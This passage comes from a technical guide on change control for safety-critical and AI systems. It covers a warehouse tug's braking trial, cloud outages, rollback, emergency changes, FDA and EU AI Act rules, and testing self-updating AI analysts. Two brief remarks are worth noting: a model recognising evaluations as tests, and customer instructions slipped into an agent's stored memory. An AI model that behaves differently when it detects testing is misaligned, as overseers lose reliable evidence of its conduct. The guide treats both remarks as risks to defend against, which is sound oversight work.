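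These comparisons don't show that boards are useless, because boards tend to review the riskiest changes, and DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals. A board could therefore prevent some failures and still have a high failure rate, just as roads with speed cameras may have more accidents than roads without them. The approval rate is ambiguous too, since proposers may fix weak proposals before submitting them. But a board that hasn't rejected anything in a year would do well to test its review with a deliberately flawed proposal.

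DORA's data come from surveys of people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) draws on five years of studies and finds high performers in both regulated and unregulated industries, so the objection isn't limited to start-ups. Respondents estimate the failure rate for the main application or service they work on, as the survey question in LaunchDarkly's *Top 3 takeaways from the State of DevOps 2019 report* shows. This rate measures the share of changes that fail, not how much harm each failure does. A team can often undo a faulty website update within minutes, but it can't undo a collision between a tug and a cleaner.

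DORA recommends keeping approval but having colleagues who know the system review each change, automating the tests, and identifying high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. Review by a colleague also satisfies the common requirement that nobody approve their own change. DORA would keep the board for decisions that weigh speed against business risk and need senior sign-off. Forrester's own survey, reported in *The New Change Management*, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and failure rates, but a strong one between effective change management and keeping services available. In the FCA review, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes.

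The tug's approval fits this advice fairly well. Engineers who know the vehicle did the technical checking, and the head of safety doesn't repeat it. She would probably find fewer faults in the braking software than the verifiers did. Her job is to decide the trade-off between false stops and missed people. DORA might still call four gates heavyweight, which would be a fair criticism for a minor change, such as one to a chatbot's greeting.

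### The decision on P31

The head of safety doesn't adopt revision 5 because the benefit is small, most of the evidence about missed people is simulated, and nobody knows how staff will behave around a tug that stops closer to them. But a short trial would add little risk. In 500 hours, or about two months, the tug should encounter 13 or 14 crossings. The chance that the change causes an extra miss in that time is about 1 in 1,500, or 1 in 270 on the pessimistic estimate.

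The trial can test whether revision 5 reduces false stops. In 500 hours, B12 would make about 31 or 32, while revision 5 should make about 20. If the change had no effect, a count of 20 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. The trial can't test safety in the same way, because a tug that missed 1 person per 1,000 crossings would still get through 14 crossings without a miss 98.6% of the time.

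Before deciding, she calls the verifier who wanted the longer test. He accepts a trial with one tug but thinks the company should run the longer test before using revision 5 at other sites. She agrees and includes his view in the decision entry.

| Field | Decision D13 |
|---|---|
| Proposal revision | P31, revision 5, against B12 |
| Outcome | Approved for trial |
| Decided by | Head of safety, who has authority over changes at one site that may increase the risk of a collision |
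| Reasons | 46 fewer false stops per 2,000 hours may justify one more simulated miss per 20,000 crossings; the trial will show whether the benefit is real |
| Results relied on | Impact analysis, replay and simulation of revision 5; both verification attempts |
| Disagreement | One verifier wants about 15,800 crossings before any use at other sites |
| Limits | One tug at one site; 500 operating hours or ten weeks, whichever comes first |
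| Conditions | No driving at shift changes; clean lens and working light sensor at the start of each shift; staff briefed on the smaller gap; ceiling cameras record all crossings; supervisor writes down beforehand which results would end the trial early |
| Resulting baseline | None |

The conditions come mostly from the list of unknowns. For example, the tug stays parked at shift changes because groups of people walk through the aisles then. Where possible, software should enforce the conditions. The end of the trial is a good candidate, because people are likely to forget it if the tug is running well. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a policy decision should come with obligations for software to carry out, such as an audit or a notification.

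The entry creates no new baseline, so if the tug breaks down during the trial, the technician's restore tool will load B12. The supervisor will then have to put revision 5 back deliberately.

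## Releasing the change, establishing the new baseline and going back

Decision D13 allows the warehouse to run revision 5 of P31 on one tug for 500 hours. Nobody has loaded it yet, and B12 will remain the baseline throughout the trial. The record needs separate entries for approving a change, loading it and making it the new baseline, because each can happen without the next.

| Entry | What it records | For the tug |
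|---|---|---|
| Approval | An authorised person allowed the revision to run, within limits | D13 |
| Release | Someone loaded the revision on a particular unit at a particular time | Readings of the tug's settings before and after loading |
| New baseline | A complete configuration replaced the old one as the approved state | B13, if the head of safety adopts the change |

Suppose the head of safety signs D13 on Monday and a technician loads revision 5 on Thursday. False stops on Tuesday are still evidence about B12, but someone reading a record with only an approval date would attribute them to revision 5. A change can also be loaded on only some machines, or run for weeks as a trial and never become the baseline.

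A release has four steps:

1. Release the change to a small part of the system, with stop conditions fixed beforehand.
2. Widen the release in steps.
3. Audit every unit to confirm that its running state matches the approved revision.
4. Establish the new baseline, and keep the old one, marked as replaced.

### Stop conditions and wider release

A stop condition is a result that pauses or ends a release. Someone should write it down before the release starts, because a team that has spent months on a change can easily find reasons to continue after a bad first week.

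Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, automates this for its software. Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues explain in *Scaling with safety* that each engineering team chooses measurements and limits for its own service, such as fewer than 0.1% of requests returning a server error. The release software takes these measurements where the new code is running, then continues the release, pauses it or restores the old version. Cloudflare also runs its stop conditions on data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have triggered.

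The shift supervisor can check her own conditions in a similar way. She first considers ending the trial if the tug makes six false stops within 50 hours. B12 averages about three in that time. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 10% of 50-hour periods, or roughly four times in the 2,000-hour log. The rule would have about a 15% chance of ending the trial even if revision 5 worked as predicted. She chooses these conditions instead.

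| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The tug touches a person or fails to brake in time for one | Park the tug and end the trial |
| The tug stops less than 0.5 m from a person | Park the tug until an engineer finds the reason |
| The light sensor indicates daylight while the ceiling cameras record poor light | Park the tug and reload B12 |
| A ceiling camera fails | Park the tug until someone repairs the camera |
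| The tug makes its 32nd false stop | End the trial and reload B12 |

Without the condition about cameras, the trial could record no misses because nobody was watching. The limit of 32 false stops is about what B12 would produce in 500 hours. If the replay was right, revision 5 has only about a 1% chance of reaching it.

The warehouse has one tug, so it can't widen the release. A company with 100 tugs might go from 1 to 5, then to 25, and then to all of them, with a decision at each step. A fault that appears once per 1,000 operating hours has a 39% chance of appearing if one tug runs for 500 hours, and a 92% chance if five tugs each run for 500 hours. If engineers pause a release, they should also resume it in steps. Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists resuming in steps among the repairs after an incident involving paused updates to network gateways.

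### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's gradual releases didn't cover its configuration files. In November 2025, one of those files caused what the company called its worst outage since 2019.

The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that a bot detector takes as input. The detector is a machine-learning model that scores each request to a website so that customers can block automated traffic. Software rebuilt the file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the detector could keep up with attackers (Cloudflare, 2025).

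That morning, engineers changed the permissions of the database behind the file so that users could see details of some underlying tables they could already access. The query that built the file asked for a table's columns but didn't specify which database to look in, so it now also returned duplicate columns from the underlying tables. The new file contained more than 200 features. The software that handles web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200, well above the 60 or so in use, and it crashed when it read the file.

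Cloudflare says the file doubled in size. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how the file passed the limit.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two affected services reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier version |
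| 14:24 | They stop new files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place across the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Finding the cause took much longer than replacing the file. Engineers were applying the permission change gradually, so at first only part of the database produced bad files. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept failing and recovering. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence. A single list of recent changes that included each generated file might have helped them find the cause sooner.

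Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have blocked many real visitors. An alarm that counted only error pages would have missed this.

### Generated data as a configuration change

People had written the query and changed the permissions, but software produced the bad feature file and released it without anyone proposing it. The file was still part of the configuration because it determined what the detector took as input.

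A person can't approve a file every five minutes, or 288 files a day. An organisation can instead treat everything that produces the file as a configuration item, including the query and the database permissions. Anyone who wants to change the permissions then has to submit a proposal, and the impact analysis can follow the links from the database to the query, the file and the detector.

Software should also check each new output file before any machine loads it, and keep the previous file if the new one fails. Checking for duplicate names or counting the features would have caught the fault in November. The record should contain each file's digest and release time, so that investigators can tell which file a machine was using.

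Many AI systems have files like this. For example, a company chatbot may answer from a search index that software rebuilds every night from the company's documents. If someone deletes a folder of refund policies in the afternoon, the chatbot may give different answers the next morning, even though nobody has changed its prompt or model.

### The December outage and Cloudflare's repairs

On 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had begun to increase how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customer traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within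 seconds.

Switching it off triggered a years-old programming error in the older traffic software. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts arrived within three minutes, but by then the change had already been deployed everywhere.

The engineers released one change carefully but sent another, which seemed harmless, to the whole network at once. A team is likely to repeat this mistake if it chooses the release method by how risky a change feels. Turning something off is also a change, and this kind of rule had never been turned off that way before.

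Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, identifies instant release as the main thing the two outages had in common. The company already released new software to its own employees first, then to free customers, then to a growing share of the rest, and it planned to release configuration the same way. Each team would define in advance how to measure success, how to widen the release and what to do if a step failed.

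The company announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a program receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the program either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it, depending on what its team chose in advance. Cloudflare prefers to let traffic through when the bot detector has this problem, whereas the warehouse would prefer the tug to stop.

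Cloudflare claims that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since a gradual release would probably have exposed both faults while they affected only a small share of traffic. But the report gives no figures for how many faulty changes the new system has caught.

### When a bad change passes every stage

Gradual release works only if a problem appears before the next step. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a case at Microsoft where the problem appeared too late. Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, released customers' settings in stages and checked the health of its servers at each stage. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every check because it crashed the servers only later, when they cleared out old data. By then the configuration had spread worldwide, and the release system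 had saved it as the "last known good" version, which it used for automatic rollback.

The software treated the configuration as safe to return to because the servers had run without trouble for a few minutes. A completed release doesn't create a baseline in the operating record. Several older baselines should stay available in case the most recent one contains the fault.

Microsoft now requires servers to finish processing a new configuration before a release stage can pass, and it has added stages and longer waits between them. These precautions increased the time to release a customer's change from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. Microsoft planned to reduce this time by giving each server a separate process that tries new configurations first and carries no customer traffic. It later reported that the work on releasing configurations was complete.

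### The release audit

A release audit reads back the units' configurations and compares them with the approved revision. It uses the same two-way comparison as a routine drift check, but it must cover every unit and finish before anyone establishes the new baseline.

The trading firm Knight Capital skipped this step in 2012 and lost over $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, and no second person checked. The missed server still had old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new release reused the setting that activated that old code. On 1 August, the server sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes.

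Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but doing so couldn't reveal that nobody had updated one of the eight servers. Checking one server at random would have had only a one-in-eight chance of finding the mistake. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

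### What a rollback can't restore

Going back to an earlier version is often the quickest fix, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. But it can make the problem worse if engineers restore only part of the old configuration. During the Knight incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, while orders kept arriving with the reused setting. Those servers then began to run the old code too. Disconnecting the system from the market first would have been safer, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do so.

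A rollback also doesn't undo what the new configuration did while it was running. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure caused by the company's own resilience work. A new cleanup task was supposed to remove customers' internet address ranges that were awaiting deletion. Its request left one field empty, so the system returned every customer range, and the task started deleting them all. By the time engineers stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total.

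Restoring service then took more than four hours. Some customers could switch their own ranges back on, but about 300 ranges had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Recovery was harder because one database held both the settings customers had chosen and the live state of the network. Cloudflare plans to separate the two and keep snapshots that it can restore quickly. The operating record separates baselines from running states for a similar reason.

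A rollback can fail when the new version has saved files that the old one can't read. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends changing a data format in two phases. Engineers first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once every server has that version, they start writing the new format. If the second phase goes wrong, they can return to the first-phase version, which reads both formats. This method can't recover deleted information, and freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* lists dropping a database column among the changes that are hard to undo.

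An AI assistant that keeps notes about its users has a similar problem. If a faulty prompt leads it to note that a customer is entitled to a refund, restoring the old prompt does not remove the note, and the assistant may act on it months later. Each note should include the number of the configuration that produced it, so the team can find and review every note from the faulty period.

The old version may no longer exist when someone needs it. AWS offers a release method that runs the old and new versions side by side, but it allows instant rollback only during a set "bake time", then removes the old version's tasks. A supplier may also have retired the model that an old baseline specifies. Someone should occasionally load an old baseline on a test system and record whether it still runs.

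Even a perfect technical rollback can't restore people's habits. If the staff had spent a year working beside a more cautious tug, B12 could be less safe than it was before, with the same settings.

### Emergency changes

Sometimes waiting for four gates would do more harm than skipping them. If the tug's light sensor jams on "daylight" at two in the morning, the shift supervisor should be able to act immediately. These rules limit what can go wrong:

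1. Named people may make emergency changes, and only from a short list.
2. Every emergency change has an expiry time.
3. The person who makes it records it at once.
4. The team completes the skipped gates afterwards.
5. An emergency state never becomes the baseline without a decision.

At the warehouse, the list allows the supervisor to park the tug, lower its speed cap or reload a named earlier baseline. She can't raise the braking threshold, because that change isn't urgent, even on a busy night.

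The authority should be narrow, but enough people need to have it. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept engineers out of tools they needed, and some of those tools depended on the failing network. Only a handful of people had emergency access, which Cloudflare calls "break glass". Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 services and practised with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

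When an emergency change reaches its expiry time, the tug parks itself unless an authorised person renews the change. It does not restore the baseline automatically, because that could bring back the danger that led to the change. Until the expiry time, the drift check treats the emergency settings like those of an approved trial.

Routine maintenance can bypass safeguards as easily as emergency work can. Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked a faulty configuration, but on 9 October 2025 engineers bypassed the system while cleaning up stuck data by hand. The configuration spread and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that cleanup work must now go through the same stages as any other change.

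Temporary fixes also tend to stay in place. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had worked around it, including who approved their emergency changes and whether they planned to undo them. When a team completes the gates it skipped, it may be tempted to approve a change because it has already run for a week without trouble. The reviewers should judge the change as if it had not been released, and remove it if it fails.

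### The tug's trial and baseline B13

A technician loads revision 5 and reads back the settings, and then the tug starts its trial. After 500 hours, none of the stop conditions has occurred and the tug has made 19 false stops. The replay predicted about 20, while B12's usual rate would have given 31.5. If the rate had not improved, 19 or fewer false stops would occur only about 1% of the time.

But the trial conditions could have reduced the false stops. A technician made sure the lens was clean before every shift, and the tug stayed parked at shift changes. To separate these effects from the threshold's effect, the engineer runs detector 4.1 on the tug's recordings from the whole trial and looks for moments when B12 would have braked and revision 5 didn't. There are 12, all in empty aisles.

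B12 would therefore have made 31 false stops in the same conditions, and revision 5 avoided 12 of them, or 39%. With such small numbers, the long-run reduction could plausibly be from about 24% to 56%. The benefit is real, but the trial can't confirm that it meets the target of a one-third reduction.

The ceiling cameras recorded 14 crossings and no misses. As expected, 14 crossings are too few to confirm the rate of missed people, so the evidence for that rate still comes from the simulation and the verifiers' test.

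The software parks the tug at 500 hours, and a technician carries out the audit. The main computer matches revision 5, but the backup computer, which takes over if the main one fails, still has B12's threshold of 0.60 for all lighting. After a failure, the tug would have been running a different configuration from the one on record. This put nobody in danger, because the backup would have braked more readily. The technician confirms from the log that the backup never took over, so the trial results remain valid. The technician then loads revision 5 on the backup, reads both computers again and attaches the readings.

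The head of safety then adopts the change in decision D14. The software confirms that B12 is still in force and saves D14 and B13 together.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | B13 |
| Stated use | Towing carts inside the warehouse, except at shift changes |
| Items | Detector model 4.1; braking threshold 0.65 in daylight and 0.60 otherwise; the rule that selects the threshold from the light sensor; speed cap 10 km/h; all other items, each at a listed revision |
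| Created by | Decision D14 |
| Replaces | B12 |
| Status | In force |

The stated use is narrower than B12's because nobody has tested revision 5 with groups of people. D14 also keeps the start-of-shift checks of the lens and light sensor, and names B12 as the baseline that the supervisor may reload in an emergency.

B12 stays in the register, marked as replaced, with a copy of every file it needs. Before the tug goes back to work, the technician loads B12 once to make sure it can be restored, then loads B13 and reads the settings again. The company's other sites can't use the new threshold until the verifiers have run the longer test of about 15,800 crossings.

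## Approving kinds of change in advance, and systems that keep learning

P31 changed only one threshold, but getting from the complaint to B13 took two rounds of verification, a 500-hour trial and two decisions by the head of safety. That pace suits a braking threshold that changes once a year. But if the supplier retrained the detector every month, a new version would arrive before the warehouse had finished testing the previous one.

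Advance approval is one way to keep up with changes. The approver decides once on a kind of change, including its limits and tests, and each instance can then go ahead if it stays within the limits and passes the tests. Because nobody decides on each instance separately, the limits and tests have to be good enough to catch a bad one. Medical regulators have worked out in some detail what such an approval should contain.

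### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer may need to apply again before making a significant change. For AI software that improves as it trains on more data, this could mean a new application for every retraining. Under the FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan for future changes with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

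A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Stroke-detection software illustrates how these parts work together. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist. It detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one (its specificity). A hypothetical plan for a similar program might look like this.

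| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same model on more scans from the same types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How to collect and label scans; test on scans the developers have not seen; require at least 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity; how to release the update and inform hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the program worse for patients who are rare in the new data, so the protocol also tests each age group separately |

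Suppose the manufacturer then develops three updates.

1. A retrained model reaches 89% sensitivity and 90% specificity and passes for every age group. The manufacturer releases it without a new application.
2. The next model reaches 91% and 86%. It finds more strokes but fails the limit on specificity, so hospitals keep the previous version.
3. An engineer adds blood pressure from patients' records, and both scores improve. The plan covers only retraining on scans, so the manufacturer has to apply to the FDA.

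The last result may frustrate the manufacturer, but there is a good reason for it. Feng and colleagues point out that the values in patients' records, and which of them are missing, can change over time. The plan's tests were designed for scans and might not detect these changes.

StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that predetermined change control plans are only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a manufacturer doesn't need one to correct a spelling mistake. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios for less obvious cases.

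The description of modifications deserves the closest reading, because the manufacturer has an incentive to make it as broad as the FDA will accept. A description such as "improve the model" would cover almost anything, so no one could choose suitable tests for it.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Article 3(23)).

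| Change to a system that ranks job applicants | Foreseen? | Affects compliance or purpose? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within documented limits | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Moving to a faster server | No | No | No |
| A new model that falls short of the accuracy requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using the system to choose whom to dismiss | No | Yes | Yes |

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the original assessment. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

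Even when an update is permitted, users may be unable to tell why the system now gives a different answer to the same input, a problem Ferrario and Hatherley call "update opacity". A doctor may have learned over a year which of the stroke program's alerts to doubt, and that knowledge may be wrong after retraining. Telling users about every update would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling them when a change is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. For the tug, the company could brief staff whenever an update changes the usual stopping distance by more than 20 cm.

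### An advance approval for the tug

Under both the FDA's plans and the AI Act, people still decide which changes are acceptable, but they do so before the changes exist. This makes it harder to choose tests. By testing revision 4, the verifiers learned that it could miss a person in front of a grey rack. Someone writing a general approval for threshold changes would have had to choose tests that could reveal such a problem without knowing about it.

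Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify when a change can only make the system more cautious. Suppose B13 uses its daylight threshold of 0.65 when the light sensor reads at least 300 lux, and 0.60 below that. As winter approaches, the shift supervisor wants to be able to raise the 300 lux limit. A higher limit means the tug uses the 0.60 threshold more often, so it brakes in every frame where B13 would, and perhaps in others. The head of safety approves this kind of change.

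| Field | Decision D15 |
|---|---|
| Kind of change | Raise the light level at which the daylight threshold applies |
| Range | From 300 lux, the value in B13, to at most 500 lux |
| Test for each change | In a replay of the last 500 hours, the tug brakes in every frame where B13 would and makes at most 63 false stops per 1,000 hours |
| Who may use it | Shift supervisor |
| Limits | Four changes within 12 months |
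| Ends early if | Anyone changes the detector, the light sensor or the braking rule |
| Record | A proposal, test results and a new baseline for each change |

If the supervisor raises the limit to 350 lux and the replay passes, the software creates B14, and D15 serves as the recorded decision that every new baseline needs. The supervisor has to file an ordinary proposal to lower the limit again in spring.

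The range in D15 is measured from B13, not from the latest value. If each change could instead raise the current limit by 20%, four changes would take it from 300 to about 622 lux, well beyond what the head of safety intended.

### How small losses add up

The same arithmetic is more dangerous when each change can make a system slightly worse. Suppose a program is 90% accurate, and an update passes if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. A second rule requires each update to stay within two points of the original.

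| Version | Compared only with the previous version | Also compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| After update 1 | 89% | 89% |
| After update 2 | 88% | 88% |
| After update 3 | 87% | 88% (update rejected) |
| After update 10 | 80% | 88% |

Without the second rule, ten updates can raise the share of wrong answers from 10% to 20% even though each update passes. The nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 has the same weakness because it allows "minimal" increases in risk.

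Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", and Feng and colleagues tested whether it could happen to medical software. In their simulation, a developer proposed a new version at each of 200 time points. An update was acceptable if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. The researchers made each proposal 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse, so both fell over time. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. They ran each simulation 50 times.

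| Rule for accepting an update | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly worsened | Final sensitivity when proposals rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, a rule that compared each proposal only with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing only with the original version prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates. Once the software had improved, a much worse version could still beat the weak original. The team therefore needs a fixed earlier baseline, but it should also compare each update with the versions approved since then, or at least with the best of them.

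The stricter rule slows improvement somewhat. When proposals offered large improvements, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period under this rule, compared with 77.1% when updates only had to match the last approved version. Both rules reached about 80% in the end.

A more serious weakness appeared when the simulated conditions kept changing, so that a version that was better at one time was worse later. The stricter rule then ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because it had approved versions that looked good only temporarily. The follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for rules that limit errors under such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

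### A limit on errors over a system's lifetime

Even when updates are compared with the right versions, a bad one can pass by chance if there are enough attempts. The verifiers allowed P31 only two attempts, but a system that proposes its own changes could make dozens in a day.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, preprint, October 2026) proposes a limit on false positives that covers every update the system will ever receive. The paper studies "AI analysts", agents that analyse data and make a decision, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance in the same way as the original. In that example, a false positive would be declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't, and the limit allows this in at most 5% of cases where the drugs really are different.

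Each proposed update goes through the same steps:

1. The validator, the software that runs the tests, freezes the new version so that nobody can change it during testing.
2. If the version uses a new kind of information, the validator adds test scenarios in which that information varies.
3. It generates new data for every scenario, all of it from cases where a positive decision would be wrong.
4. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same data.
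5. It calculates an upper limit for the new version's error rate in each scenario.
6. The new version goes into service only if every upper limit is at most 4.52%.

The limit is 4.52% instead of 5% because the tests can let through a version above the limit. The method allows a 0.5% chance that this ever happens. In the worst case, that version would always be wrong, so the total chance of a false positive is at most 0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452) ≈ 0.05.

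The method keeps the lifetime risk at 0.5% by giving each update a smaller share of that risk than the one before. It reserves 0.1% for uncertainty about the reference analysis and divides the other 0.4% among the updates. Update number *r* receives 0.004 × 6/(π²*r*²), which is 0.24% for the first and 0.0024% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 0.4%, however many updates there are. A failed update also uses up its share, since a developer could otherwise resubmit it until it passed by luck.

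Smaller shares require more test data, but the amount grows slowly. An update that adds no positive decisions to those of the reference analysis needs 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario if it is the first update and 4,050 if it is the thousandth. This is practical because simulated data are easy to generate. Feng and colleagues relied on patient data, which are harder to obtain. They limited the expected number of bad approvals only within a moving window of time, so their limit allows several over a long enough period.

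The same schedule would require long tests for the tug. If the verifiers wanted at most a 5% chance of ever passing a tug that misses at least 1 person per 1,000 crossings, the first update would need 3,492 crossings without a miss. The tenth would need 8,095, which would take about 17 working days. A tug with a true miss rate of 0.25 per 1,000 crossings would complete 8,095 without a miss only 13% of the time, so the verifiers would need an even longer test that allowed a few misses.

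### How well the method worked

Sun and colleagues tried the method on two AI analysts, one for drug studies and one for deciding whether to launch new features in a shopping app. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times for each method of accepting updates.

With no checks, the error rate reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the product tests. With the new method, it never exceeded 4.5%. The analysts still improved. Their power, or ability to detect real effects, reached 82% and 96% of what it was when the researchers selected updates using much better estimates of the analysts' error rates.

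Accepting any update that improved performance gave no protection, and the error rate in the product tests reached 81.7% under this rule. An analyst that launches more features will also launch more good ones, so counting only those successes can favor a careless analyst.

Reusing a fixed set of test cases let through a version with an error rate above 5% in 4 of the 20 runs for drug studies, but in none of the runs for product tests. In the product tests, it also gave slightly higher final power than the new method. A fixed set can therefore be good enough if it happens to include the conditions in which updates go wrong.

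### Matching the evidence to the kind of change

Some updates need no new simulation because a logical argument already limits their error rate. The preprint divides changes into six kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect any decision | New report layout | Proof that the same code makes the decision from the same inputs |
| Keeps the permitted routes to a decision and the fixed calculation at the end of each | New language model or edited prompt | One earlier test of all the routes together |
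| Can only refer more cases to a person | Stricter rule for asking for help | None |
| Can only give a positive decision where the reference analysis does too | An extra check that can veto | Proof that it works this way |
| Chooses among tested analyses, using information unrelated to their results | Analysis chosen by the study's design | Tests of each analysis |
| Anything else | New rule for excluding data | New simulations and a share of the lifetime risk |

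Someone can replace the language model without a new test only if the model chooses among routes that software enforces and never calculates anything that enters the decision. The earlier test counts a case as positive if any of the routes would give a positive result, so a worse model's choices can't push false positives above the limit. A worse model could still make the analyst useless by referring every case to a person, because the guarantee covers only false positives.

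The guarantee also requires that the simulated data resemble the real data and that the analyst cannot tell them apart. The second condition is doubtful for language models, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests as tests. The analyst must also run only once on each case, because with an error rate of 4.5%, rerunning it up to ten times until it gives a positive result could raise the rate to 37%.

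Sun and colleagues checked scenarios beyond those originally tested. In the drug example, the error rate exceeded 5% in 24 of 690 additional scenarios but never rose above 5.8%, which is reassuring. In both experiments, though, fixed code calculated the final decision, and the researchers tested that code without running the language model each time. The results are weaker evidence about an agent whose language model makes the decision itself, such as a chatbot that decides whether a customer deserves a refund.

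### Retraining, self-edited prompts and stored memories

What an approver can safely allow in advance depends on how the system learns.

**Retraining** produces a new model file, so a team can freeze and test each version before using it. Choosing the training data is harder. If the supplier retrained the tug's detector only on the 180 stops under B12, 70% of the examples would be false stops, and none would show a person the tug had missed. The detector might learn to ignore both reflections and people who look like reflections. The advance approval should specify where the data come from, who labels them, and what test the new model must pass.

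**Self-edited prompts** have effects that are hard to predict, so it is easier to limit what the agent can do under any prompt. For example, the refund tool could reject any request above $50 or without a valid order number. An agent could then edit its own prompt without being able to grant a $500 refund. But with 200 conversations a day, refunds of $50 each could still cost $10,000 a day, so the tool needs a daily limit too. These limits don't cover tone or accuracy, so the team should still test each new prompt for those.

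**Stored memories** can change an agent after every conversation. In the scheme by Sun and colleagues, an analyst whose memory grows with each study becomes a new version each time, so its memory has to stay frozen between approved updates. That would be too strict for a customer service agent that needs to remember a customer's preferred language. A team can separate two kinds of memory:

- Facts about one customer go into fixed fields, such as language or delivery address, that the agent reads only when serving that customer. The team approves the fields in advance.
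- General lessons, such as "customers who mention a lawyer should get a refund", go into a queue as draft proposals. The agent can't use them until someone approves them.

The fixed fields matter because free text could contain an instruction from the customer. The team should also test the agent with realistic memories already stored, because a test with an empty memory mainly shows how the agent behaves on its first day.

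### Freezing, batching or allowing change within limits

An organisation can freeze a system, collect changes into batches for approval, or let the system change within tested limits.

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Earlier test results stay valid for longer | The system can't adapt or improve | Serious harm and stable conditions |
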